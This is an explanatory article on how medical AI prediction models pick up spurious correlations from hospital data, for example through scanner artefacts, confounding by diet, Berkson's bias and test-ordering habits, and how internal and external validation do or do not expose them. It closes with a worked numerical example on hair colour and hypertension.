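# Spurious Correlations in Medical AI: How Models Learn Incidental Patterns from Hospital Data, and How These Are Found and Removed

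## How a hospital prediction model is trained and tested

In medical AI, a spurious correlation is an association between a patient characteristic and a disease that no longer holds when a prediction model is used in a different place, at a different time or under different working practices. For example, dark-haired patients in one hospital's records might happen to have high blood pressure more often than fair-haired patients. A model trained on those records could learn to use hair colour to predict high blood pressure. If the association doesn't exist at another hospital, using hair colour will make the model's predictions there worse.

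A model that relies on such an association is using a shortcut. Whether anyone notices the shortcut depends largely on how the developers train the model and whose records they use to test it.

### From records to a probability

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a disease now or that something will happen later, such as death or readmission. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are over 300 models for cardiovascular disease and over 600 for the course of covid-19, and that very few prediction models reach routine use.

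A hospital prediction model takes in facts about a patient, called input features, such as age, a laboratory result, or the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray. The correct answer for that patient is called the label, and it is usually a yes or no, such as whether a diagnosis was recorded. Developers train the model on past patients for whom they have both the features and the label. The model contains adjustable numbers, a handful in a simple regression and often millions in a deep neural network. A training program makes predictions for the past patients, measures how wrong they are, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

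The measure of error is the training loss. The usual choice is log loss, also known as cross-entropy, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe as a central quantity in fitting both regressions and deep networks. For a single patient it is

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *y* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and *p* is the probability the model gave. A sick patient who got a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total. A sick patient who got 0.2 adds 1.61. Training tries to make the average over all patients as small as it can.

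This formula does not refer to medicine. Any feature, whether hair colour or blood chemistry, gains influence if using it lowers the average loss. Van Calster and colleagues class log loss as "strictly proper", which means that its expected value is best only when the model gives the correct probabilities. This is a useful property, but the probabilities need only be correct for the population that supplied the data. In the invented hospital, dark-haired patients have high blood pressure more often, so a model that ignores hair colour, and has no other feature carrying the same information, gives slightly wrong probabilities there and has a higher loss. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) write in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* that learning algorithms "will use whatever signals are available" to do well on the data they are given.

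### Thresholds and measures of performance

To turn a predicted probability into a decision, the hospital sets a threshold and classifies every patient at or above it as high risk. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be based on the harms of false positives and false negatives, not on a statistical optimum. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries have proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

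The common performance measures are easiest to understand from a small table. Suppose a model gives each of 100 made-up patients one of three probabilities of having a disease, and 20 of the patients have it.

| Probability from the model | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

With the threshold at 0.10, the model flags everyone in the first two rows. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 64 of 80, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all patients it classifies correctly, here 81 of 100, or 81%.

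Raising the threshold to 0.50 makes the model flag only the first row. Sensitivity drops to 60% and specificity rises to 95%. Accuracy rises to 88%, although the model now misses eight sick patients instead of three. A rule that calls everybody healthy would be 80% accurate but detect no sick patients, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when most patients are well.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher predicted probability in 1,232 pairs, and the two tie in 300. This gives 1,232 + 150 = 1,382 out of 1,600, an AUROC of 0.86.

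AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether they are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. ADNEX did underestimate risk, though less severely, in 894 women recruited after those in the development data. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

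### Held-out patients from the same hospital

Testing a model on the patients it was trained on overstates its performance. Collins and colleagues measured this effect using records from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They predicted death within 28 days from four real clinical predictors and ten variables of random noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples, starting at 200 patients, and tested each one on its own training patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The inflated scores come from overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training sample. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* attributes this to the fitting procedure, which looks for the best model for the development sample, including its peculiarities.

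Developers usually hold some patients back from training and test the model on them. They might assign 80% of patients at random to training and keep 20% for the test. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) split their data this way in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, assigning whole patients so that two X-rays of the same person could not end up in different sets. In k-fold cross-validation, developers divide the patients into k groups and use each group once as the test set. Bootstrapping draws repeated samples, with replacement, from the full set of patients. Collins and colleagues prefer both methods to a single random split, which wastes data in a small dataset and adds little in a very large one. All of these are internal tests, because the test patients come from the same source as the training patients.

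Internal tests work well against overfitting. If a pattern occurs by chance only in the training patients, a model that relies on it will score lower on the held-out patients. But the hair-colour pattern in the invented hospital runs through all of that hospital's records. Random assignment puts it in both parts about equally, so using it raises the model's test score just as it raised the training score. Ong Ly and colleagues make the same argument about scanner settings and other traces of how a hospital collects its data, and conclude that cross-validation doesn't fix the problem. Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a random split "independent", since both come from one data source. Collecting more patients from the same hospital doesn't help much either, because it mostly measures the local pattern more precisely.

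*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives a simple example in which all the scans of one disease come from one manufacturer's machines and all the scans of a second disease come from another's. If the make of machine is easier to recognise than the disease, the model will learn the make and could classify the training set perfectly. It would do just as well on held-out scans with the same arrangement. On a test set where half the scans of each disease come from each manufacturer, its accuracy would drop to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

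*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar demonstration with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so the network could separate the two classes by shape, position or the number of white pixels. Testing it on pictures from the same source could not show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had relied on position.

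### Patients from other hospitals

An external test uses patients from a hospital that supplied no training data, though Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, also count new patients from a different time as external. Testing on later patients at the original hospital can catch changes over the years, but the scanners and local habits may be the same as in the training data.

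Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Kelly and colleagues list many sources, including equipment, coding definitions, laboratory assays and the mix of patients. Practice also changes over time within a single hospital, and introducing a predictive model can itself change what staff do. Not every shift does harm. If a second hospital differed only in having more dark-haired patients, the invented model's probabilities would still hold, but they would not hold if the link between hair and blood pressure were absent there.

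The drop in performance on external tests varies widely. Across 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries, Ong Ly and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.87 on internal tests and 0.68 on external ones. One chest X-ray model trained on a Boston hospital's images fell from 0.85 to 0.73 on images from Stanford, while a Stanford model tested on the Boston images fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. A covid-19 model fell from 0.99 to 0.64. The team attributes much of the loss to shortcuts, which is plausible, but the drop alone can't establish this because patients and labelling practices also differ between hospitals. For models that predict acute kidney injury in intensive care, the review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports smaller drops, often between 0.05 and 0.1.

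A fixed threshold can also work well on one dataset and poorly on another. Kelly and colleagues cite a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity, at the same threshold, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. This means it wrongly flagged about 43 of every 100 normal images in the worst dataset and none in the best.

Many models never undergo an external test. Of the 162 models in *Diagnostic Risk Prediction Models for Upper Gastrointestinal Cancers*, 33 had an external test, 91 had only an internal one and 38 had neither. Passing an external test doesn't prove that a model is safe, either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that the same shortcut can be present at both the training and test hospitals, which keeps the external score high.

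### Tables, images and notes

Some records are tabular, with one row per patient and one column per feature. If the table includes hair colour, a developer can see the named column, question whether it belongs and delete it. Deletion may not be enough, since other columns can carry some of the same information.

Images and free text have no such column. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) names scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts in imaging. A model can pick these up even if nobody enters them as features, and they need not be confined to one part of the image.

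The best-known evidence concerns self-reported race, which radiologists cannot read from an X-ray. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks that identified Black patients from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. To locate the information, they divided each image into nine squares and trained again with one square blacked out. The AUROC, now for White patients against all others, was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. Training on a single square gave between 0.60 and 0.88, so there was no obvious region to crop out. Body mass index predicted race barely better than chance, and dimming the brightest pixels to suppress bone density made little difference to the networks' performance.

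The same team took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to predict race from what the network had already computed. The new layer's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 for Black patients, so the diagnostic network contained information about race. The researchers think its diagnoses likely depended on that information, but this experiment does not show that they did.

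Recent models still encode patients' demographics. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, examined RAD-DINO, a network that turns a chest X-ray into a list of 768 numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier recovered sex from those numbers with an AUROC of 1.00, age group with 0.90 and race with 0.78. They then applied a mathematical procedure meant to erase whatever a linear classifier could read, but a small neural network still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.994.

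Clinical notes can also reveal a patient's race when they don't mention it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, deleted explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two large hospitals, in Boston and New York. Their best models still distinguished Black from White patients with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.78, whereas 42 physicians who read redacted notes could not do so accurately. Some clues were diagnoses, such as sickle cell anaemia. Others were observations that nurses chose to record, such as bruising or redness, which pointed to White patients. Even after the researchers removed the strongest clues from the Boston notes, the model still performed well above chance.

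Language models also convert a note into internal vectors, long lists of numbers that other software may store and reuse. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a model discharge notes to summarise, without the race field from the patient's record, and tried to recover recorded race from its vectors. They could retrain the model until one chosen vector contained almost no recoverable information about race, but race remained substantially easier to recover from the average of the vectors for the same text.

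## What makes a correlation spurious

An X-ray or a nursing note that reveals a patient's race makes a model's predictions worse only when race is spuriously correlated with the disease. Such a correlation can arise by chance, from a third factor tied to both race and the disease, or from the way patients enter the records. Collecting data from more patients at the same hospital removes only the correlations that arise by chance.

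### Chance

Suppose the invented hospital has records for 200 patients, 100 with dark hair and 100 with fair hair. Overall, 40% have high blood pressure (hypertension), and in the wider population hair colour has nothing to do with it. The two groups will still rarely have exactly the same rate, because each is a sample of only 100. The standard error measures how far the gap between them typically strays from its true value of zero:

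√[0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

If 47 dark-haired and 33 fair-haired patients have hypertension, the gap is 14 percentage points, about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time (p ≈ 0.04). Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, so a developer who looked only at hair colour might well think the pattern was real.

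But hospital records contain many other attributes. If a developer tests 100 irrelevant attributes that are independent of one another, about five will pass at the 0.05 level. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0005 here. The hair-colour gap would then have to reach about 24 points to pass, and a gap of 14 points would fail even if it were real.

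Such results can be hard to interpret. In *Sex differences in hypertension incidence and risk factors*, Rezaianzadeh, Ghoddusi Johari and colleagues (2024) followed 7,710 adults in southern Iran for about five years. After adjustment for other factors, people with green eyes developed hypertension at about two thirds the rate of everyone else (hazard ratio 0.66 in men and 0.64 in women). The confidence intervals reached 0.99 and 0.97, so each only just excluded no difference. The researchers had also examined dozens of predictors, from napping to kidney stones, so some associations could have appeared by chance. The similar result in both sexes counts somewhat against that explanation, and the researchers cite an earlier study that agrees with theirs, but they acknowledge that nobody has established a genetic link between eye colour and blood pressure.

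There is less evidence for hair colour. Frost, Kleisner and Flegr (2017), in *Health status by gender, hair color, and eye color*, surveyed about 7,000 Czechs and Slovaks, who rated their own hair colour and health. Darker hair had no significant association with heart or vascular problems in either sex, but redder hair was weakly associated with them in women. The survey did not measure blood pressure.

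A larger sample solves the problem of chance. With 20,000 patients instead of 200, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and a 14-point gap would almost never arise by chance. About five in 100 irrelevant attributes would still be significant at the 0.05 level, but most of their gaps would be under two points, too small to change many predictions.

Randomly splitting the original 200 records is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because if the whole set has a 14-point gap, the training and test parts will each tend to have a gap of about that size. Exposing the gap as spurious requires new patients, though they can come from the same hospital.

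### Confounding

Suppose that dark hair and hypertension really are correlated in the region around the hospital. Hair colour runs in families, families share a diet, and the dark-haired families there happen to eat saltier food. Diet is a confounder, a third factor tied to both the feature and the outcome. The gap in hypertension rates might be hard to distinguish from noise with 200 patients but would be unmistakable with 20,000, which would reassure a developer who had worried about chance. But the model would still give wrong probabilities in a region where diet and hair colour were unrelated.

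Geneticists call their version of this problem population stratification. It occurs when a study mixes ancestry groups that differ in how common a gene variant is and, for some unrelated reason, in how common a trait is. Their standard example, in use since at least 1994, is a gene for eating with chopsticks. Hamer (2000), in *Beware the chopsticks gene*, calls the story apocryphal. In Hamer's version, a researcher collects DNA from several hundred students and asks how often they use chopsticks. One genetic marker accounts for nearly half the variation, and the researcher finds the same marker again at a second university. The marker is in an immune system gene whose variants differ in frequency between Asian and white students, and the two groups differ in how often they use chopsticks for cultural reasons.

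The false association held at the second university, even though the people and place were new, because the mix of ancestry and culture was the same. An external test of a medical model can likewise fail to expose a confounder if the new data contain the same confounding pattern.

Among the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of type 2 diabetes, researchers found that one gene variant seemed to protect against the disease. Later work indicated that the variant was mainly a sign of European ancestry, which was associated with a lower risk. Hamer cautions, however, that geneticists often blame stratification when a finding fails to replicate and have rarely proved that it was the cause.

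Geneticists have an unusually good way to check whether ancestry explains a correlation between a gene and a disease. A parent who carries two different versions of a gene passes each one to a child with probability one half, whatever the family's ancestry. If a version has nothing to do with the disease, affected children should have inherited it from such parents about half the time. A clear departure from one half is therefore evidence of a real connection. Geneticists can also adjust for ancestry statistically. *Genome-wide study of hair colour in UK Biobank*, which compared red-haired people with brown- and black-haired people, did this with 15 summary scores computed from the participants' DNA.

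Hospital data seldom offer a comparison as clean as the one within families, and developers can adjust only for recorded variables. Flegr and Sýkorová (2019), in *Skin fairness is a better predictor for impaired physical and mental health*, surveyed 4,117 people to follow up the earlier Czech results. Redder hair was again associated with worse health on many measures, but most of these associations disappeared once the analysis included skin tone. The survey asked about skin tone only because the team used the wrong questionnaire module when they meant to ask about wavy hair.

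Researchers can agree that a correlation is real but disagree about its cause. *Genetic Ancestry, Social Classification, and Racial Inequalities in Blood Pressure* describes a long dispute over the finding that darker-skinned African Americans had higher average blood pressure than lighter-skinned ones. Some researchers took this as evidence of a genetic predisposition. Others argue that the way society classifies people by race affects their income, where they live and how much discrimination they face, all of which can affect blood pressure. If they are right, the association could be much stronger in some societies than in others.

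Doctors' own decisions can also produce a misleading correlation. The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought that people with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help faster. These explanations are plausible, but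 they rest on clinical judgement, and nobody ran an experiment to check them.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had the same fault, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma. Their main worry was that the networks might contain other such patterns that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer, readable type of model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets. It too gave patients with asthma a lower risk, along with those who had chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The team suspects that earlier or more aggressive care also explains the results for lung disease and chest pain.

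Intensive care was associated with both asthma and survival, so it fits a broad definition of a confounder. Many epidemiologists would call it a mediator, because asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival. On that view, a history of asthma lowered these patients' risk of dying by changing how doctors treated them. The correlation was therefore causal, but still unsafe to use for deciding whom to send home.

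### Selection

A correlation can also appear in hospital records when there is none in the surrounding population. In an example with invented rates, a town has 5,000 fair-haired and 5,000 dark-haired people, and 40% of each group have hypertension. The hospital admits half of those with hypertension because of their blood pressure. Independently of this, it admits 10% of fair-haired and 1% of dark-haired people for skin cancer.

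| | Fair-haired | Dark-haired |
|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| People with hypertension | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Admitted, with hypertension | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| Admitted, without hypertension | 300 | 30 |
| Share of admitted patients with hypertension | 78.6% | 97.1% |

Of the 1,100 fair-haired patients with hypertension, 1,000 were admitted for blood pressure. The other 100 are a tenth of the 1,000 fair-haired patients admitted for skin cancer. People without hypertension enter the records only if they are admitted for skin cancer, and ten times as many fair-haired people as others do. The fair-haired group therefore includes more patients with normal blood pressure, which produces a gap of 18.5 points even though hair colour and hypertension are unrelated in the town. Epidemiologists call this Berkson's bias, a form of collider bias.

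If a family doctor used a model trained on these records to screen the whole town, the model would estimate the risk at 97% for dark-haired people and 79% for fair-haired people, when the true risk for both is 40%.

Developers can also introduce a selection effect when they decide which records are complete enough to use. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, grouped by the physical-status class that anaesthetists assign before an operation. Patients in class 4, who are severely ill, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. A rule that keeps only patients with plenty of data therefore keeps a larger share of sick patients than of healthy ones. If some healthy people also have plenty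 of data, for example because their employer provides regular check-ups, then in the remaining records working for that employer could appear to protect against illness.

### A definition that depends on the use

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. It comes from coincidence or from a third variable that affects the other two. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give an example that shows why this definition is awkward for prediction. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the brightness can help predict the tide. Blocking the moonlight would not change the tide, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is stable, and a model that used it might do reasonably well. The asthma correlation, by contrast, was arguably causal but dangerous to use.

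Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that machine learning researchers rarely address causation directly when they call a correlation spurious. Some mean that it is irrelevant to the task or that a human wouldn't use it. Others mean that it fails on new data or that it causes harm.

Defining a spurious correlation as one a human wouldn't use rules out too much in medicine, because a model might find a real early sign of disease that no radiologist can see. Relevance is hard to judge without relying on what the developer intended. Harm matters a great deal, but a stable correlation can be harmful too. Bell and Wang give the example of filters for abusive language. References to minority groups really are correlated with abuse, but a filter that relies on this will penalise innocent posts.

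That leaves failure on new data, which is closest to what a hospital cares about, but this criterion needs a limit. As Bell and Wang point out, one can always imagine conditions in which a given correlation doesn't hold, so no correlation could survive every possible change.

A prediction model needs correlations that hold where it is used, whether or not they are causal. A correlation is therefore spurious for a particular use if it fails under the changes of place, time or practice expected in that use. Let *P*ₑ(disease | attribute) be the probability of disease given the attribute in setting *e*. The correlation is stable if this probability stays about the same in every setting the model is meant for.

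By this definition, the chance gap in the first 200 patients is spurious for practical purposes, because it will probably disappear in the next few thousand. The diet pattern holds in its region as long as people there keep eating the same way. Whether a purely local model may use it is a separate question. The skin-cancer pattern holds for patients whom this hospital admits but fails when anyone applies the model to the whole town.

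The same correlation can be spurious in one use of a model and not in another, as with the pneumonia model. The slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describe the unrepaired version as a good model for health insurers that needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to forecast deaths under the care that patients normally receive, and patients with asthma did die less often under that care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide on admission would change the care. If it sent patients with asthma home because their predicted risk was low, it would take away the treatment that had made the risk low. The changes a model must withstand therefore include those caused by its own use.

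People choose how a clinical model is used, but once a hospital has said where and how it will use the model, whether a correlation holds there is a factual question that data can help answer. Bell and Wang's conclusion that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder" therefore goes a little too far for clinical models. Judgement is still needed to decide how much a correlation must weaken before it counts as spurious. If a 14-point gap shrank to 12 points at another hospital, few people would call the correlation spurious, but there is no obvious point between 12 and zero where that changes.

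### Age, symptoms and test orders

Age is a difficult case because it affects the risk of many diseases and can also act as a shortcut. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) notes that removing information about age, sex or skin tone can make a model clinically worse. Breast cancer is more common in women, for example, and melanoma in people with lighter skin.

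The strength of the link between age and disease in a dataset depends partly on which patients are included. In the chest X-rays that Brown and colleagues used, patients with fluid around the lungs were on average about three years older than patients without it. The researchers widened this difference to 11 years by preferentially removing older patients without the condition and younger patients with it. A model trained on the altered data would correctly link age with the disease but overestimate the strength of the link, because the effect of ageing itself had not changed.

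It is therefore better to ask whether a particular association between age and disease is stable than whether age is a spurious feature. Brown and colleagues instead call an effect of age a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This test is practical, but a local pattern can improve performance on local data, so we still need to ask whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Hospital practice can also affect how risk varies with age. Caruana warns that sudden jumps in predicted risk at round-number ages almost always reflect human behaviour or policy.

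A symptom raises a different difficulty because the disease causes it. Swollen ankles can be a sign of heart failure, but reducing the swelling with compression stockings doesn't treat the heart. In the pneumonia data, high blood urea nitrogen was associated with a higher risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that high levels can indicate kidney damage, heart failure or bleeding in the gut. A model can use such signs safely as long as the body keeps producing them, and hospitals keep measuring them, in the same way. Treatment can change the signs. For example, fever is a less reliable sign of infection on a ward where most patients take paracetamol.

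It can be hard to tell whether something is a symptom. In *Prediction of Hypertension Based on Facial Complexion*, the 394 participants with hypertension had darker and redder faces on average than the 705 without it. High blood pressure might affect the complexion, but the two groups also differed in most of their general characteristics, and more than half of the hypertensive group were taking medication for the condition. The difference in skin colour could be due to those other characteristics or the medication instead.

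The hardest case is a laboratory test that predicts death simply because somebody ordered it. In the pneumonia model, patients whose urea nitrogen had not been measured had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. The time of the order can also be informative. Hospitals usually draw routine blood samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, while a patient who suddenly gets worse may need a test at any hour. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day when a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Researchers later found that staff had tested the sicker patients more often,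 which explained at least part of the rhythm.

A test order has no effect on the disease, but it is informative because it reflects a clinician's suspicion. Its correlation with patient outcomes lasts only as long as doctors' ordering habits do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die, and that doctors order a certain test for 300 patients, including 80 of those who die. The death rate is then 27% among tested patients and 3% among the rest. If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, the death rate among tested patients falls to 10%, although nobody's health has changed. A model that had learned to treat the order as a sign of high risk would now overestimate the risk for most patients.

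Even without a named feature for whether a test was ordered, a model may still get that information from the results. The pneumonia records used a zero for any urea nitrogen or heart rate value that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal. For heart rate, this applied to 91% of patients, and no values between 40 and 120 were recorded. A model given only the results therefore also learned which patients had seemed to need measuring. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) notes that, for newer models too, the pattern of missing tests can carry clinical context even after a program fills in the missing values.

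Whether a test order is a spurious predictor therefore depends on how likely ordering habits are to change while the model is in use. These habits differ between hospitals and can change suddenly with a new protocol, so a model meant for several hospitals or several years should probably not depend on them. Even where the habits are stable, the prediction may be of limited use. If a model rates a patient as high risk mainly because a doctor ordered an urgent test at three in the morning, that doctor already knew the patient was in trouble.

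## A worked example: hair colour and blood pressure

To see how much damage the salty-diet pattern could do, suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 patients. Half come from a town where everybody eats a salty diet, and half from places where nobody does. Hypertension affects 60% of the patients from the town and 20% of the others, and hair colour makes no difference to the rate within either group. But 80% of the patients from the town have dark hair, compared with 20% of the others.

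Salt does affect blood pressure. *Design of a Nutritional Survey to Detect High Dietary Salt Intakes* (Jiménez Rodríguez, Palomo Cobos and colleagues, 2023) cites pooled trials in which cutting sodium to recommended levels lowered systolic pressure by an average of 5.7 mm Hg in people with hypertension. The 40-point difference between the town and elsewhere is made up, though, and is probably much larger than salt alone could produce.

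| | Dark-haired patients | With hypertension | Fair-haired patients | With hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the town | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| From elsewhere | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

Hair colour makes no difference among patients from the town, or among patients from elsewhere. The 24-point gap appears only when the hospital pools the two groups, because 80% of dark-haired patients come from the town, compared with 20% of fair-haired patients. The rate is therefore 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% among dark-haired patients and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% among fair-haired patients.

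Medical papers often report such a gap as an odds ratio. The odds of hypertension are 260 to 240 for dark-haired patients, or 1.08, and 140 to 360 for fair-haired patients, or 0.39. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.8. Among patients from the town alone, the odds ratio is exactly 1.

### Predicting from hair colour alone

A model given only hair colour will minimise its log loss by assigning dark-haired patients a probability of 0.52 and fair-haired patients 0.28. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags everyone with dark hair. This is correct for the 260 dark-haired patients with hypertension and the 360 fair-haired patients without it, so its accuracy is 62%, compared with 60% for flagging nobody.

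Its sensitivity is 260 out of 400, or 65%, and its specificity is 360 out of 600, or 60%. A yes-or-no feature gives only one point on the ROC curve between the two ends. By the usual convention, which *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes, straight lines join the points. The area under them is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the AUROC is 0.625. Counting pairs of patients gives the same answer.

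Which patients the model flags at the threshold depends on a narrow margin. If the hypertension rate in the town were 55% instead of 60%, the rate among dark-haired patients would be 48%, and the model would flag nobody. It would then be as accurate as using no model, although its probabilities would still differ by hair colour. With the original rates, it flags all dark-haired patients and no fair-haired ones, a much wider gap than the 24 points in the data.

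Suppose two other hospitals use this model. Each has 1,000 patients, of whom half have dark hair and 40% have hypertension, as at the first hospital. At the second hospital, hair colour is unrelated to diet. At the third, the link is reversed, so 20% of patients with a salty diet have dark hair, compared with 80% of the rest.

| | Home hospital | Second hospital (no link) | Third hospital (reversed link) |
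|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired patients with hypertension | 260 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 140 of 500 |
| Fair-haired patients with hypertension | 140 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 260 of 500 |
| Correct predictions | 620 | 500 | 380 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

At both new hospitals, the model is less accurate than flagging nobody, which would be right for 60% of patients. At the third hospital, it also ranks patients worse than random guessing. The prevalence of hypertension and the share of dark-haired patients are the same at all three hospitals, so a developer who compared only those two figures would not foresee the failure.

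The 50% accuracy at the second hospital depends on half of its patients having dark hair. If only 20% had dark hair, the model would flag fewer people and be 56% accurate, and if 80% did, it would be 44% accurate. The AUROC would be 0.5 in each case, because hair colour there is unrelated to hypertension.

### Adding diet

Suppose the home hospital also knows exactly what each patient eats. Whether their hair is dark or fair, 60% of patients on a salty diet have hypertension, and 20% of the others do. Hair colour would not improve the predictions of a model that already used diet, and with enough data a logistic regression would give it a weight of zero. The model would flag everyone on a salty diet, correctly classifying 300 patients with hypertension and 400 without it. Its accuracy would be 70% and its AUROC 0.71. Both figures would be the same at the other two hospitals if half the patients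 at each ate a salty diet and diet affected them in the same way.

This result requires that diet is measured accurately and is the only reason hair colour and hypertension are correlated. If the town's dark-haired residents also drank more alcohol than its fair-haired ones, for example, hair colour could keep some weight even after the model took diet into account. In a small sample, hair colour would also pick up some weight by chance.

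Hospitals rarely know exactly what a patient eats. The standard way to measure salt intake is to collect all of a patient's urine for 24 hours. Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues note that primary care rarely does this because it is cumbersome. A questionnaire is much easier, but people make mistakes when they fill it in.

### A questionnaire that is right 80% of the time

Suppose 80% of patients on a salty diet answer "salty" and 80% of the others answer "not salty". Suppose also that mistakes are equally common whatever the patient's hair colour or blood pressure. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a patient really eats a salty diet, given their hair colour and their answer. For a dark-haired patient who answers "salty", it is

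(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 94.1%

In the numerator, 0.5 is the share of patients on a salty diet, the first 0.8 is the share of those who have dark hair, and the second 0.8 is the share who answer correctly. The other term in the denominator covers dark-haired patients who don't eat a salty diet but answer "salty" by mistake. For a fair-haired patient who gives the same answer, the probability is

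(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 50%

The dark-haired patient's risk of hypertension is therefore 0.941 × 60% + 0.059 × 20% = 57.6%. The fair-haired patient's is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, which is 17.6 points lower even though both gave the same answer. If both had answered "not salty", their risks would be 40% and 22.4%, also a gap of 17.6 points.

| Hair and answer | Patients | On a salty diet | With hypertension |
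|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, "salty" | 340 | 320 | 196 (57.6%) |
| Dark, "not salty" | 160 | 80 | 64 (40.0%) |
| Fair, "salty" | 160 | 80 | 64 (40.0%) |
| Fair, "not salty" | 340 | 20 | 76 (22.4%) |

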